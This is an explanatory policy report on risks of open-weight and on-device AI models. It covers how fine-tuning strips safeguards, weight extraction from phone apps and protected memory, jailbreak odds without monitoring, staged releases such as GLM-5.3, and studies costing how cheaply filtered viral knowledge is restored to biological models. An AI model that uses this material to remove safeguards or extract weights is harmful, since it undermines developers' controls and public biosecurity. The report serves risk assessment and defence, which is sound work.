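| TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering | Hundreds of steps | It takes a lot of computation and can damage other abilities |
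| Filtering of training data | Up to 10,000 steps | The model can use information supplied from outside |

These figures don't form a precise ranking, because a step can use more or less data and the researchers tested different models against different attacks. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because of its cost and because it had resisted fine-tuning poorly in earlier tests. Tse and colleagues warn that evaluation methods can make a safeguard look more durable than it is. The number of fine-tuning steps also doesn't measure how well a safeguard resists other kinds of attack.

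*Decoy Direction Optimization* targets the easy, automated methods used to make most altered copies. It modifies a finished model to make these methods harder to use. This could be worthwhile because people who rely on ready-made software may give up when it stops working.

The first person to alter an open-weight model successfully can share the result. If a new defence raised the cost of altering a model from $100 to $100,000, it would stop nearly everyone acting alone. But if one group paid and 10,000 people downloaded its copy, the cost would be $10 per person. A defence therefore has to deter the most capable group willing to publish an altered model, not just the average user.

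Better AI may weaken these defences further. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that once an attacker has an AI agent that can do the necessary engineering, lack of expertise is no longer much of an obstacle, leaving only the cost. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this sufficiently burdensome.

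"Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management" lists 16 unsolved technical problems. Developers don't know how to filter training data reliably across many languages, or whether a model can develop dangerous abilities from documents that each look harmless. They also lack dependable ways to test models against realistic tampering and to track modified copies after release.

Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by encrypting models so that they run only after authorised decryption. Tse and colleagues consider this promising, but nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier-size model. An encrypted model would also not be open in the usual sense, because someone would decide who could run it. Guerra says it is unclear whether developers will ever make safeguards tamper-resistant, though she adds that closed models can also be tampered with.

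### The staged release of GLM-5.3

If safeguards don't last after the weights are published, the developer's best chance to limit harm is before publication. Z.AI released GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that had refused none of SaferAI's dangerous tasks, in stages. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then opened access more widely, including through an API, and published the weights last.

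Z.AI could still have changed its plans at each earlier stage. Partners might have found a dangerous ability that the company's own tests had missed, and the API let the company see how people used the model. Security teams could also use the new model to look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had unrestricted access to the model.

These advantages ended at the last stage, when Z.AI published the weights. It then had no more control over them than if it had published them on the first day. Staging therefore reduces long-term risk only if the developer is willing to stop before publishing the weights, or if the developer or others fix problems during the delay. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a practical example of a cautious release, but three Z.AI employees contributed to their framework. Tse and colleagues do not report what the security partners found or what result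 would have made Z.AI withhold the weights.

Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 a few weeks earlier, had also offered the model before publishing its weights. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026) reports that British and American government testers published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, which found that the model's safeguards failed to stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations. Moonshot still published the weights within days.

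### How much time withholding the weights buys

By keeping a dangerous model closed, a developer withholds the capability from the public only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. How long that takes depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary. Zhang cites an estimate of six months to a year from the research institute Epoch AI. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* gives the gap as about 15% in performance, which can't be converted into months without knowing how fast models are improving.

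The gap also depends on the task. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day of its release, Kimi K3 had replaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding (programming the parts of a website that users see). Yet Moonshot says the model still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall. A regulator concerned about biology would need to know the gap in biology, and a frontend coding leaderboard is a poor guide to it.

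SaferAI's finding suggests planning for a gap of only a few months. If the gap is four months, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model in January would be in an open-weight model by May. That may be long enough to fix many of the software flaws a new model can find, or for DNA companies to update their screening, but it is probably too short to develop and stockpile a new vaccine.

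Even a short delay in publishing the weights can prevent some harm. In the invented example from earlier, the open release added 0.0072 successful attacks a year and the API added 0.0004. Offering only the API for the first four months would avoid about 0.0023 added attacks, provided the delay did not also make the danger end later. That condition holds if the danger ends on a fixed date, such as when better defences come into use. If defences improve only in response to the release, the delay postpones the harm rather than preventing it.

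Comparing public models can understate how much time defenders have, because closed developers sometimes have a capability long before they sell it to everyone. Zhang notes that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of cyber concerns. Defenders who get early access to such a model can prepare before its public launch as well as during the gap that follows.

For a company that publishes weights, the relevant gap is its lead over the next open developer, which may be much shorter. If a competitor will publish an equivalent model in three weeks, a company that withholds its weights delays open access to those capabilities by only three weeks. If all the leading open developers held back, the delay would last until another group caught up. Most of the open models in these comparisons come from China, so Chinese policy could change the gap more than any single company's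 decision. The day after Kimi K3's release, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, but The Wire China reports that limits on openness may now be necessary.

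## On-device deployment: the model runs on hardware the user holds

With on-device deployment, the vendor sends users a locked copy of the model to run on their own hardware. A hospital can then keep patient data in the building, as it could by running published weights on its own computers. The vendor locks the copy to try to keep the control that a developer gives up by publishing weights.

### Phones, browsers and sealed servers

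Most locked models are on consumer devices. Phone makers and app developers install small models on millions of phones and laptops, and some websites send a model to the visitor's browser. The vendor doesn't know most of the owners, and anyone can buy a phone and attack the lock.

Browsers offer the weakest protection for a model's weights. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) lists WebAssembly, a format for running programs inside a web page, as one way to isolate a local model. But this isolation mainly protects the computer from the web page and does little to hide the weights from the computer's owner.

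Some AI models that run on phones have no protection on their weights. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's Gemma 4 family, which has two versions for mobile devices, as an example of the move towards running models on phones. Google publishes Gemma's weights, so running it on a phone is open-weight use.

A vendor might instead supply a hospital or national laboratory with a server that holds a sealed, encrypted copy of the model's weights. The vendor knows who the customer is, can inspect the machine, and can put penalties in the contract. Far fewer people have a chance to attack this copy than one distributed on phones. But a server can hold a much larger and more capable model than a phone can, and the customer's staff may have months alone with the hardware.

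### The case for running a model locally

The main benefit of on-device deployment is privacy. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that rules in health care and finance typically limit what organisations may send to outside servers. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes local language models that anonymise radiology reports and offline chatbots that help people manage high blood pressure. Lawyers may also avoid hosted models because a provider's logs could expose confidential conversations with clients.

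Researchers may need to keep their questions private as well as their data. A company that asks a hosted model to improve an unpublished protein reveals to the provider what it is working on. Other users have no reliable internet connection, or work in a laboratory that keeps its computers offline for security.

Sokhansanj writes about open models, which offer privacy and also free users from a provider's rules, prices and decisions to end a service. A locked model offers the privacy without most of that freedom. Its users also have to trust that software they cannot inspect is not sending their data to the vendor, though a hospital can prevent this by disconnecting the server from the internet.

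Few of these uses need a dangerous capability. A model that anonymises radiology reports does not have to be good at troubleshooting virology experiments. The difficult case is a vaccine or biodefence laboratory that has secret data and also needs the most capable biological model.

### How vendors lock the weights

A vendor can combine several protections, but all of them have to work against someone who owns the machine and can install other software, examine the memory, disconnect it from the internet and keep trying for years.

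#### Encrypted weights

Encrypting the stored weights protects them from someone who copies the file out of an app or steals a server's disk, because the file is unreadable without a key. However, the computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and if they pass through ordinary memory, the computer's owner may be able to copy them from there.

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models. The researchers then ran apps with encrypted models and searched the phone's memory using simple, automated methods. In the abstract, they report extracting models from 66% of the protected apps, but in the introduction they report that the 18 different models they extracted appeared in 347 apps, or 43% of those with protection.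 Many apps used the same model, so extracting it from one app could expose it in all of them.

The share of models with no protection also varied by store, from 34% to 76% across the three stores that Sun's team examined. These figures come from *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier survey with the same short title as Huang's.

Later studies also found that models could be extracted from mobile apps. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite two results from 2024. One team reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 mobile apps (83%), and a survey of about 210,000 Android apps reported an extraction rate of about 49%. The studies used different methods and samples, so the figures do not show a trend.

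Apple leaves many of its own models unencrypted. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple devices and Apple's publicly distributed system software. They found readable weights or other learned values in 368 of them. Their test for raw weights may have misclassified some files, and a stricter version reduced the number of exposed weight files from 281 to 238. These models do jobs like filtering text messages and predicting battery use, so Apple may have seen little reason to hide them.

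None of these studies tested a model that its vendor considered dangerous, and a vendor would presumably protect such a model better. Huang and colleagues say that custom encryption and unusual software can make extraction hard. Some developers also disguise the model's structure and weights. With one such method, DynaMO, an extraction tool recovered 52.52% of the weights instead of 98.76%. But the disguised model still has to produce the right answers, so the information needed to reconstruct it must be assembled somewhere on the device.

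#### Protected processor memory

Vendors can run the model in a part of the processor and memory that the phone's main operating system cannot read. Many phones already have such an area, called TrustZone, built into chips based on Arm's designs. It can keep the weights secret even if the owner takes full control of the main operating system.

TrustZone was designed for small programs, but language models need a lot of memory. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a design presented at a conference in April 2026, tries to solve this problem by loading and decrypting parts of the model while other parts are already running. With a simple approach, preparing a model with 8 billion weights in protected memory added 11.6 seconds before it could begin to answer. A model using TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to begin its answer than the same model in ordinary memory, and then wrote 1.3% to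 4.9% more slowly.

That is a small sacrifice for keeping a valuable model secret. But Wang and colleagues tested the system on a development board, not a commercial phone, and they excluded two kinds of attack that the device's owner can attempt. They excluded physical attacks on memory because TrustZone does not encrypt memory, and they also excluded side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use.

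Other designs save memory by protecting only part of the model. In NNSplitter, keeping 0.002% of the weights in protected hardware reduced the accuracy of the exposed part to 10%. This result doesn't measure how hard it would be to reconstruct the protected weights. Huang and colleagues describe an attack, ArrowMatch, that recovered private weights from partly protected language models by using the public weights of related models. A vendor that adapts a public model should therefore be especially careful about partial protection.

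Nayan and colleagues found that many published protections were not open source or could not be reproduced, and that some performed worse on real models than their papers had reported. According to Huang and colleagues, phones still lack a widely adopted, ready-made system for running models in protected memory.

#### Remote proof of approved software

Protected memory does not help if the owner can load different software into it and have that software print the weights. Remote attestation can prevent this. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key stored in the hardware. The vendor's server checks the signature and the fingerprint, and only then sends the key that decrypts the model.

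Huang and colleagues describe Offline Model Guard, a system for phones. It checks the protected environment before delivering the encrypted model, then decrypts the model only inside that environment. After that, the phone can work offline.

Chip makers call the combination of protected memory and remote proof "confidential computing". They also build it into server processors, which makes it a natural way to protect a sealed copy in a hospital. The server could prove that it is running the approved version, with the vendor's filters switched on, before it receives the key.

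The proof covers only the software on the machine at the time of the check. It does not show who is using the model or why, and an attacker who obtained a chip's signing key could forge it. Some vendors instead have the app check itself. MMGuard, for example, makes a model useless outside its app, but the check runs on the user's device, where the user can try to alter it. A remote check is stronger because the vendor withholds the key to the model until the machine passes.

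#### Signed updates

A vendor can sign each new version of a model so that the device rejects updates from anyone else. Signing stops an outsider from replacing the model with a sabotaged one and lets the vendor deliver fixes safely, but it does not keep the weights secret.

The device also has to check model files when it uses them. According to Agyemang and colleagues, Apple devices verify the signed part of the system at startup but do not check each model file again when they use it. On a virtual iPhone that the team had jailbroken (removed Apple's restrictions from), changing 16 bytes in one weight file altered the model's answer on seven of eight test inputs, and the team saw no check that detected the change. An ordinary iPhone would block this change, so the result applies to phones whose owners have already broken the main protections. It matters for dangerous models because the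 refusal behavior they learn in training is also stored in the weights.

An owner can also decline an update or keep an old device. In 2026, researchers could still study the models in Apple's iOS 12, which was first released in 2018. Some newer models are also part of the operating system, so Apple can repair them only by updating the whole system. It delivers others separately.

#### Expiry without renewal

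A vendor can make the model stop working unless the device regularly obtains a new licence. With a 30-day licence, the model on a stolen laptop that never reconnects would stop working within a month. The vendor could also refuse to renew the licence of a customer it suspects of misuse, or require customers to install the latest update before renewal.

An expiring licence only works if the owner cannot reset the clock or alter the code that checks the date. A shorter licence gives the vendor more control but makes the model less useful to people without a connection. A laboratory that keeps its server offline might renew by having someone bring a physical key, and these visits would also allow regular inspections. Expiry has no effect on weights that someone has already extracted.

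### Which safeguards still work offline

Even if nobody extracts the weights, an offline model has fewer safeguards than the same model on an API.

| Safeguard | On the vendor's server | On a locked device without a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works unless a jailbreak gets past it | The same |
| Input and output filters | The vendor can run large filters and change them at any time | Can run beside the model, but use scarce memory and stay the same until an update |
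| Limits on use | The vendor counts requests from each account | The device can count them, if the owner cannot reset the counter |
| Central logging and review | The vendor can compare accounts and spot patterns | Lost until the device sends its records |
| Account suspension | Immediate | Delayed until the licence expires |
| Prompt repair | Reaches every user at once | Delayed until the owner installs an update |

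Without monitoring, jailbreaks are easier to find. An API provider can ban a user for repeated attempts, but an attacker working offline can keep trying different wordings unnoticed. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one success rises from about 64% after 50 attempts to about 98% after 200.

Limits on distillation weaken in the same way, because an owner can collect an unlimited number of answers without ever breaking the lock.

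A hospital or laboratory can replace some of the missing monitoring by keeping a log on the server that ordinary users cannot edit and having its own security staff review it. To protect secret data, the institution might send the vendor only the number of requests and filter alerts, and share the full log only after an incident. This arrangement could catch a dishonest employee, but it would not stop an institution that itself wanted to misuse the model.

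### When someone breaks the lock

One skilled person can extract the weights from a locked copy and share them with everyone, just as one person can remove the safeguards from published weights and share the result. One extraction is enough because every locked copy contains the same weights, even if the vendor encrypts each one with a different key.

The invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a locked model works as well as the API for one year, so that 5% of the 200 would-be misusers reach its full capability. Someone then extracts the weights and posts them online, where 90% of misusers can reach the full capability for four more years:

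*200 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 4) × 0.00004 ≈ 0.029 added successes*

| Configuration | Added successes over five years |
|---|---|
| Locked model, never extracted | 0.002 |
| Locked model, extracted after four years | 0.0088 |
| Locked model, extracted after one year | 0.029 |
| Open-weight release | 0.036 |

A lock on the weights that fails after one year prevents only about a fifth of the harm from an open release. Even a small chance of failure can account for most of the expected harm. If there is a 10% chance that someone extracts and publishes the weights after the first year, the expected total harm is about 0.0047, and more than half of it comes from that possibility.

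The 5% may be too low for a device with no central monitoring. Doubling it would double the total if the lock held for five years, but would add only 0.0004 to the total if the lock failed after one year. The calculation also assumes that whoever extracts the weights publishes them.

Vendors can also watermark the weights. Huang and colleagues describe a tool, THEMIS, that successfully watermarked models in 327 of 403 Android apps. A watermark could help a vendor prove it owns a copied model, but it would not remove the copies.

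With sealed servers, as with gated downloads, the risk of a leak rises with the number of customers. At the 1% yearly risk per laboratory used earlier, 20 laboratories would have about a 63% chance of at least one leak in five years. If the seal reduced each laboratory's risk to 0.1% a year, that chance would fall to about 10%. Nobody has published measurements showing which of these yearly rates is closer to the truth for a hospital or national laboratory.

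### Why size protects language models more than biological models

A phone's memory limits how capable a language model it can run. According to Wang and colleagues, commercial smartphones have at most 24 gigabytes of memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 8 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Even heavily compressed, Kimi K3 would need almost 60 times the 24-gigabyte maximum. Someone who breaks into a phone therefore gets a small model, while the vendor's most capable language models stay on its servers.

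This protection is shrinking as small models improve. Sokhansanj found that by early 2025 the best open models that could run on powerful home computers were only a few months behind the leading closed ones. He compared them using a ranking based on users' votes, which is a poor measure of skill in biology. The home computers were also more powerful than phones.

Biological AI models can be useful at much smaller sizes than general-purpose language models because they do a narrower job. Meta's protein model ESM-2, for example, comes in versions with 8 million to 15 billion weights. The version with 650 million weights takes up about 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits easily on a phone. But the largest version of Evo 2, a DNA model, has 40 billion weights and would take up about 80 gigabytes in the same format.

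A small model is easier to run entirely inside protected memory, but it is also easier to copy and use once extracted. A thief would not need to rent servers to run it, and limits on outgoing data protect it less. At one megabyte a second, a 1.3-gigabyte biological model would leave a network in about 22 minutes, compared with the nine days calculated earlier for Llama 3.1 405B.

Without refusal training, a biological model would also depend more on filters. A vendor could compare each input and output with a list of dangerous sequences, but an offline device would need its own copy of the list. The vendor would then have to keep both the weights and the list secret from the device's owner.

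## Why the riskiest biological models are kept out of open release

Most biological AI models, such as those that predict a protein's shape or whether a drug will bind to it, are harmless enough to publish. But a few could help someone design a more dangerous pathogen, and several groups of biosecurity experts advise developers not to let the public download those. They argue that biological models don't refuse requests, that people can alter them cheaply, that the possible harm is enormous, and that nobody can recall a published model. Only some of these claims have good evidence behind them.

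### What the experts would exclude

Carter and Butchello, who wrote the access framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), give an example of a tool at each of their four risk levels:

- Level 1 (very low risk): a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or with small molecules.
- Level 2 (low): a general model trained on protein or DNA sequences from many forms of life, which nobody has validated in a laboratory.
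- Level 3 (medium): a model that redesigns a virus common in gene therapy so that it evades existing immunity, and that probably wouldn't work for other viruses.
- Level 4 (high): a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on what different variants do.

Full open release is therefore acceptable only at level 1. Above that, a developer who hosts a tool can apply the user checks of the level below. The framework restricts public download but allows some transfers of weights. A vetted laboratory with a suitable project could receive a level 4 model, but would not be allowed to pass it on.

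A tool may belong at a higher level if its developer used new experimental data, if it can produce working designs very different from anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. Carter and Butchello admit that nobody has established the best way to assign levels. Ideally, biosecurity experts would help with each assessment, but many developers don't have access to any.

Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a US research organisation, shows how much a model's level depends on judgement. It learned from genomes across all domains of life, so it looks like the level 2 example. But Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that scientists have since designed a virus that infects bacteria and shown in the laboratory that it works, which could justify a higher level. A reviewer might also count the developers' exclusion of data on many viruses in Evo 2's favour. The framework would require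 a check before download at level 2 or above, yet anyone can download Evo 2's weights today.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, would control the training data instead of the finished model. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
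| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access, with logs and limits on downloads |
| 2 | Properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Verified identity |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease, or evade immunity and treatment | Approval of each use |
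| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a locked computer system. They would bring their code to it, and only checked results could leave. The system should block the export of raw weights from models trained on high-hazard data, so scientists could not post those models online. Bloomfield and colleagues also mention safety evaluations before a model leaves the system, so they don't intend to lock up every model trained there.

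The proposal covers only newly created data, so viral sequences already in public databases would stay there. The proposal's data levels would not restrict a general model trained on those sequences, although NTI's framework would require a check before anyone could download it. Both proposals would restrict a model built on new measurements of how dangerous variants behave.

Bloomfield and colleagues think their rules could make some open releases easier to justify, because publishing a model is less worrying if people who want to misuse it can't get the data they would need to fine-tune it. This assumes that measurements of what viruses do are more useful to a model than sequences alone, which they acknowledge might be wrong. Several existing models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will survive and reproduce. If general models learn to do this well, Bloomfield and colleagues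 say they would have to revise the levels.

Neither proposal is law. Carter and Butchello call their guidance "not prescriptive" and expect others to adapt it. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with rules for both private and government-funded laboratories, a guaranteed timeline for decisions and a right of appeal. If Congress doesn't act quickly, they want the National Institutes of Health to write initial rules. RAND has also recommended protecting biological tools and datasets, as one of nine measures described in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

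For now, developers mostly decide for themselves how openly to release their biological models. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and publishes a smaller version, ESM3-open, for academic research. Evo 2's developers published the model's weights but left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data.

### Models that don't refuse

People who ask a chatbot for help often reveal what they want to do, but a protein model receives only a string of letters and returns a score or another string. A vaccine designer and someone planning an attack might submit the same sequence, so no classifier could distinguish them by the request alone.

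In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation of RAND Europe's work, Zakaria (2026) argues that existing AI rules don't fit biological tools because policymakers designed the rules for language models. Those rules rely on content filters and refusals. Some also identify risky models by the computing power used to train them. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether computing power predicts the risk of a biological model, so a threshold designed for language models could miss a small but dangerous biological model.

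EvolutionaryScale removed ESM3-open's ability to follow prompts related to viruses and toxins, which resembles refusal training. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards.

If a chatbot refuses to operate a biological model for a dangerous purpose, that offers little protection when the model is open, because the user can choose a chatbot that doesn't refuse. Chatbots may also make the problem worse when they work as agents, because an agent can plan the steps, run the software and interpret the results, which until now has taken training. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) focuses mainly on tools that help people design or modify biological systems, especially when an AI agent operates them.

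This is a good argument against publishing the most dangerous models, but it doesn't show that hosting them is enough. A host has to add the missing safeguards by checking users, comparing sequences with a list of known hazards, or watching for unusual activity. A hosted biological model without any of these would be almost as easy to misuse as a published one until its developer noticed the misuse and switched it off.

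### Removing viral data from training

The usual safeguard for an open biological model is to leave dangerous data out of its training. For ESM3-open, EvolutionaryScale removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The company reported that this made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

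Comparing ESM3-open with the largest hosted version of ESM3 would not show how much the data filter achieved, because the open model is also smaller. The effect of filtering is similarly hard to judge for Evo 2, because outsiders don't know how well it would have performed with the viruses that were left out of its training data. A decision about open release should depend on how much of the lost ability somebody could restore, and how much that would cost.

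#### Restoring viral data to Evo 2

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans and, for comparison, another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. They then tested both copies and the original model on 12 human viruses that were not in any of the three models' training data.

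The first test measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters a model is choosing between at each position in a sequence. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random has a perplexity of 4. On the unseen viruses, the original Evo 2 scored 3.83, the copy fine-tuned on bacterial viruses scored 3.73, and the copy fine-tuned on human viruses scored 3.55. The improvement was small, and the difference between the two fine-tuned copies was not statistically significant. The copy fine-tuned on human viruses scored 2.16 on the viruses it had trained on, so it had learned those sequences much better than any general rules about human viruses.

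The other test measured how well the models could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape the immune system. None of the models had that virus in their training data. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above one that doesn't help the virus escape, so random guessing would score 0.5. The original Evo 2 did no better than guessing, and the altered version scored 0.59. EVEscape, a specialised tool for this task, scored 0.8.

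Black and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can partly undo the effects of removing data. Their results support this, though the model regained little ability. They may have underestimated how much ability can be recovered, because limited resources restricted them to running the model on short stretches of DNA, and they didn't test whether it could design sequences.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes further tests of Evo 2's grasp of viral sequences and its predictions about mutations and virulence, before and after fine-tuning. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites both studies and concludes that removing data slows or deters misuse of an open model but doesn't block it.

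#### Filtered and unfiltered twins

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison that was missing for Evo 2. The team, which includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained protein models from scratch with the same design as Meta's ESM-2, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. At each size, the team trained one model on all the data and others on data with some or all viral proteins removed. The strictest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, about 4.8% of the data. The loosest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11%.

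Filtering the training data weakened the models mainly on viral proteins. One test measured the correlation between each model's ranking of mutations and the ranking from laboratory measurements, where 1 means the rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained on unfiltered data, but by only 0.071 for models trained without any viral proteins. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both. Filtering therefore reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, because they had more to learn from the missing data.

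The filter's effect on individual virus families varied widely around the average. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the lost ability, while the mutation scores for some other families barely changed. A developer could therefore report that a filter reduced a model's performance "on viruses" even if it had little effect on the ones that worry biosecurity experts.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences. Even for the largest model, restoring the lost performance took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor and cost $47 to $79. This took at most about 0.4% of the computing used to train the model. At the same rates, restoring the model with 650 million weights cost about $15, and the one with 150 million about $1. The fine-tuned models became slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was far smaller than the gain on viruses.

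Even people without the missing data could partly undo the filtering. When the team fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original difference from the unfiltered model. An unfiltered model with the same extra training still did better, so the filter kept some of its effect.

The cost might be higher for larger models. The biggest version of Evo 2 has about 13 times as many weights as the largest model in this study. Restoring the missing ability would cost about $1,000 if the cost rose in proportion to size, or about $14,000 if it rose with the square of the size. These are rough extrapolations, since Evo 2 works with DNA and has a different design, but a small group could afford either amount. Language models don't offer much more protection by this measure. Maiwald and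 colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 for someone who already had suitable data.

The $79 figure supports only limited conclusions. The team trained only one model of each kind, all with the same basic design, and stopped training earlier than Meta had. ESM-2 models are also relatively poor at handling viral proteins, so restoring one's full performance doesn't produce a very capable tool. The tests measure how well a model makes predictions about viruses, and nobody has yet worked out how to estimate from that how much it would help someone cause harm.

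The cost also excludes finding and preparing the missing data. For protein models this is a small omission, because most of the relevant sequences are public. It would matter much more for a model whose missing data came from new, unpublished experiments. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed training data on a particular family of viruses to perform well on it, and that data on other families did not easily make up for its absence. This supports Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal to secure the most sensitive data before anyone can train on it.

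Withholding weights also does little if everything else is public. Carter and Butchello point out that a competent user with the code, the training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model. Training the largest model in the UK study from scratch would cost roughly $19,000 at the study's prices. Keeping its weights private would stop most casual users, but not a determined laboratory. Withholding weights is much more effective for large models or models trained on private data.

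### How large the harm could be

A language model might help more people do dangerous things that experts can already do. GovAI's earlier report argues that some biological tools could instead advance science itself and make deadlier attacks possible. These tools would increase the maximum harm a skilled attacker could cause, even if they didn't help beginners.

NTI's *biosecurity risks at the convergence of AI and the life sciences* warns that an engineered pathogen could do as much damage as COVID-19, or much more. In February 2025, NTI ran an exercise for senior leaders based on a fictional scenario in which extremists used AI to engineer a virus that infected more than 850 million people and killed 60 million. The exercise shows the scale of disaster that planners take seriously, but it is not evidence that one is likely.

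Even a tiny chance of catastrophe can matter if enough people could die. If a release had a one-in-a-million chance of causing 60 million deaths, the expected toll would be 60 deaths. With a one-in-a-thousand chance, it would be 60,000. A developer might accept the first risk, but not the second, for a model that speeds up vaccine research, and no existing test can distinguish between them. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* acknowledges that scientists and policymakers don't know the upper limit of the harm that AI could make possible in biology.

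Laboratory results show that parts of the danger are real. Zakaria describes researchers who used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made the viruses, which killed *E. coli*. She also cites Microsoft researchers' finding that AI-generated protein sequences could get past the screening that DNA companies use, which prompted work on better screening. Together, these results suggest that experts should not assume it will remain impossible for a model to design a human pandemic virus, though neither shows that a model can do so.

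An attacker may also need a less reliable model than a drug company does. Black and colleagues point out that a useless weapon design is only a small setback for an attacker, whereas a useless vaccine can lead to deaths. A model that usually fails could therefore still be dangerous if it occasionally succeeds, so average benchmark scores are a poor way to rule out harm. Black and colleagues want tests designed specifically to show that a particular harm is absent or very unlikely.

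### Tools that are already public

Developers can't take back a biological model once they've published it, just as they can't take back a language model, and small models spread even more easily. A survey by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, provides the strongest evidence that this matters.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* found 1,131 biological AI tools from 76 countries, identified 367 that might be at the frontier, and then chose 57 to assess in detail. It scored each of the 57 on how much it could help with misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it. It rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case assessment. Several of the Red tools could perform functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

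According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 8 of the 13 tools in the highest category were fully open. The report gives this as 61.5%, which is more precise than such a small sample supports. The researchers chose the 57 tools for their advanced capabilities and to cover different kinds of work, so the results don't show what share of all biological tools is dangerous. Most of the 57 had appeared within the previous 18 months, which suggests that the list will soon be out of date.

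Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the survey doesn't name the tools it assessed. This avoids giving attackers a list of tools to seek out, but it also means that other scientists can't check the ratings and developers can't compare a new model with those tools to see whether it goes beyond what is already available. RAND is building an online observatory that will publish summaries and reserve the more detailed assessments for trusted governments.

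Developers have already published these eight open tools, which experts consider dangerous, and nobody can now withdraw them. This supports restricting future releases, but it also weakens the case for withholding another model that does the same thing no better. A rule against open release would achieve most for models that are clearly more capable than the public ones, particularly those trained on data that nobody else has.

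### The case for publishing

#### Laboratory skill as a barrier

To turn a computer design into a pathogen, someone has to make it, keep it alive and find out whether it works. In a randomised trial with 153 novices, those who could use language models from mid-2025 were not significantly more successful at the core laboratory work than those who had only the internet. Language models helped novices much more with work on a computer. In the controlled study mentioned earlier, they made novices about four times as accurate on dual-use biology tasks.

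The two results are compatible, because a chatbot can explain a procedure without giving anyone the manual skill to carry it out. But both studies tested language models and people with little training. The people most able to exploit a biological design model already know how to work in a laboratory, and these trials provide little evidence about them.

The barrier may also be getting lower. Harvard's Belfer Center still considers the need for laboratories, trained staff, specialised equipment and experimental testing an obstacle to misuse, but a weaker one than before. It points to DNA suppliers that don't screen orders and to insiders who already have the skills and equipment. Policymakers who relied on laboratory difficulty alone would need to keep checking that the work was still difficult.

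#### Weak general models

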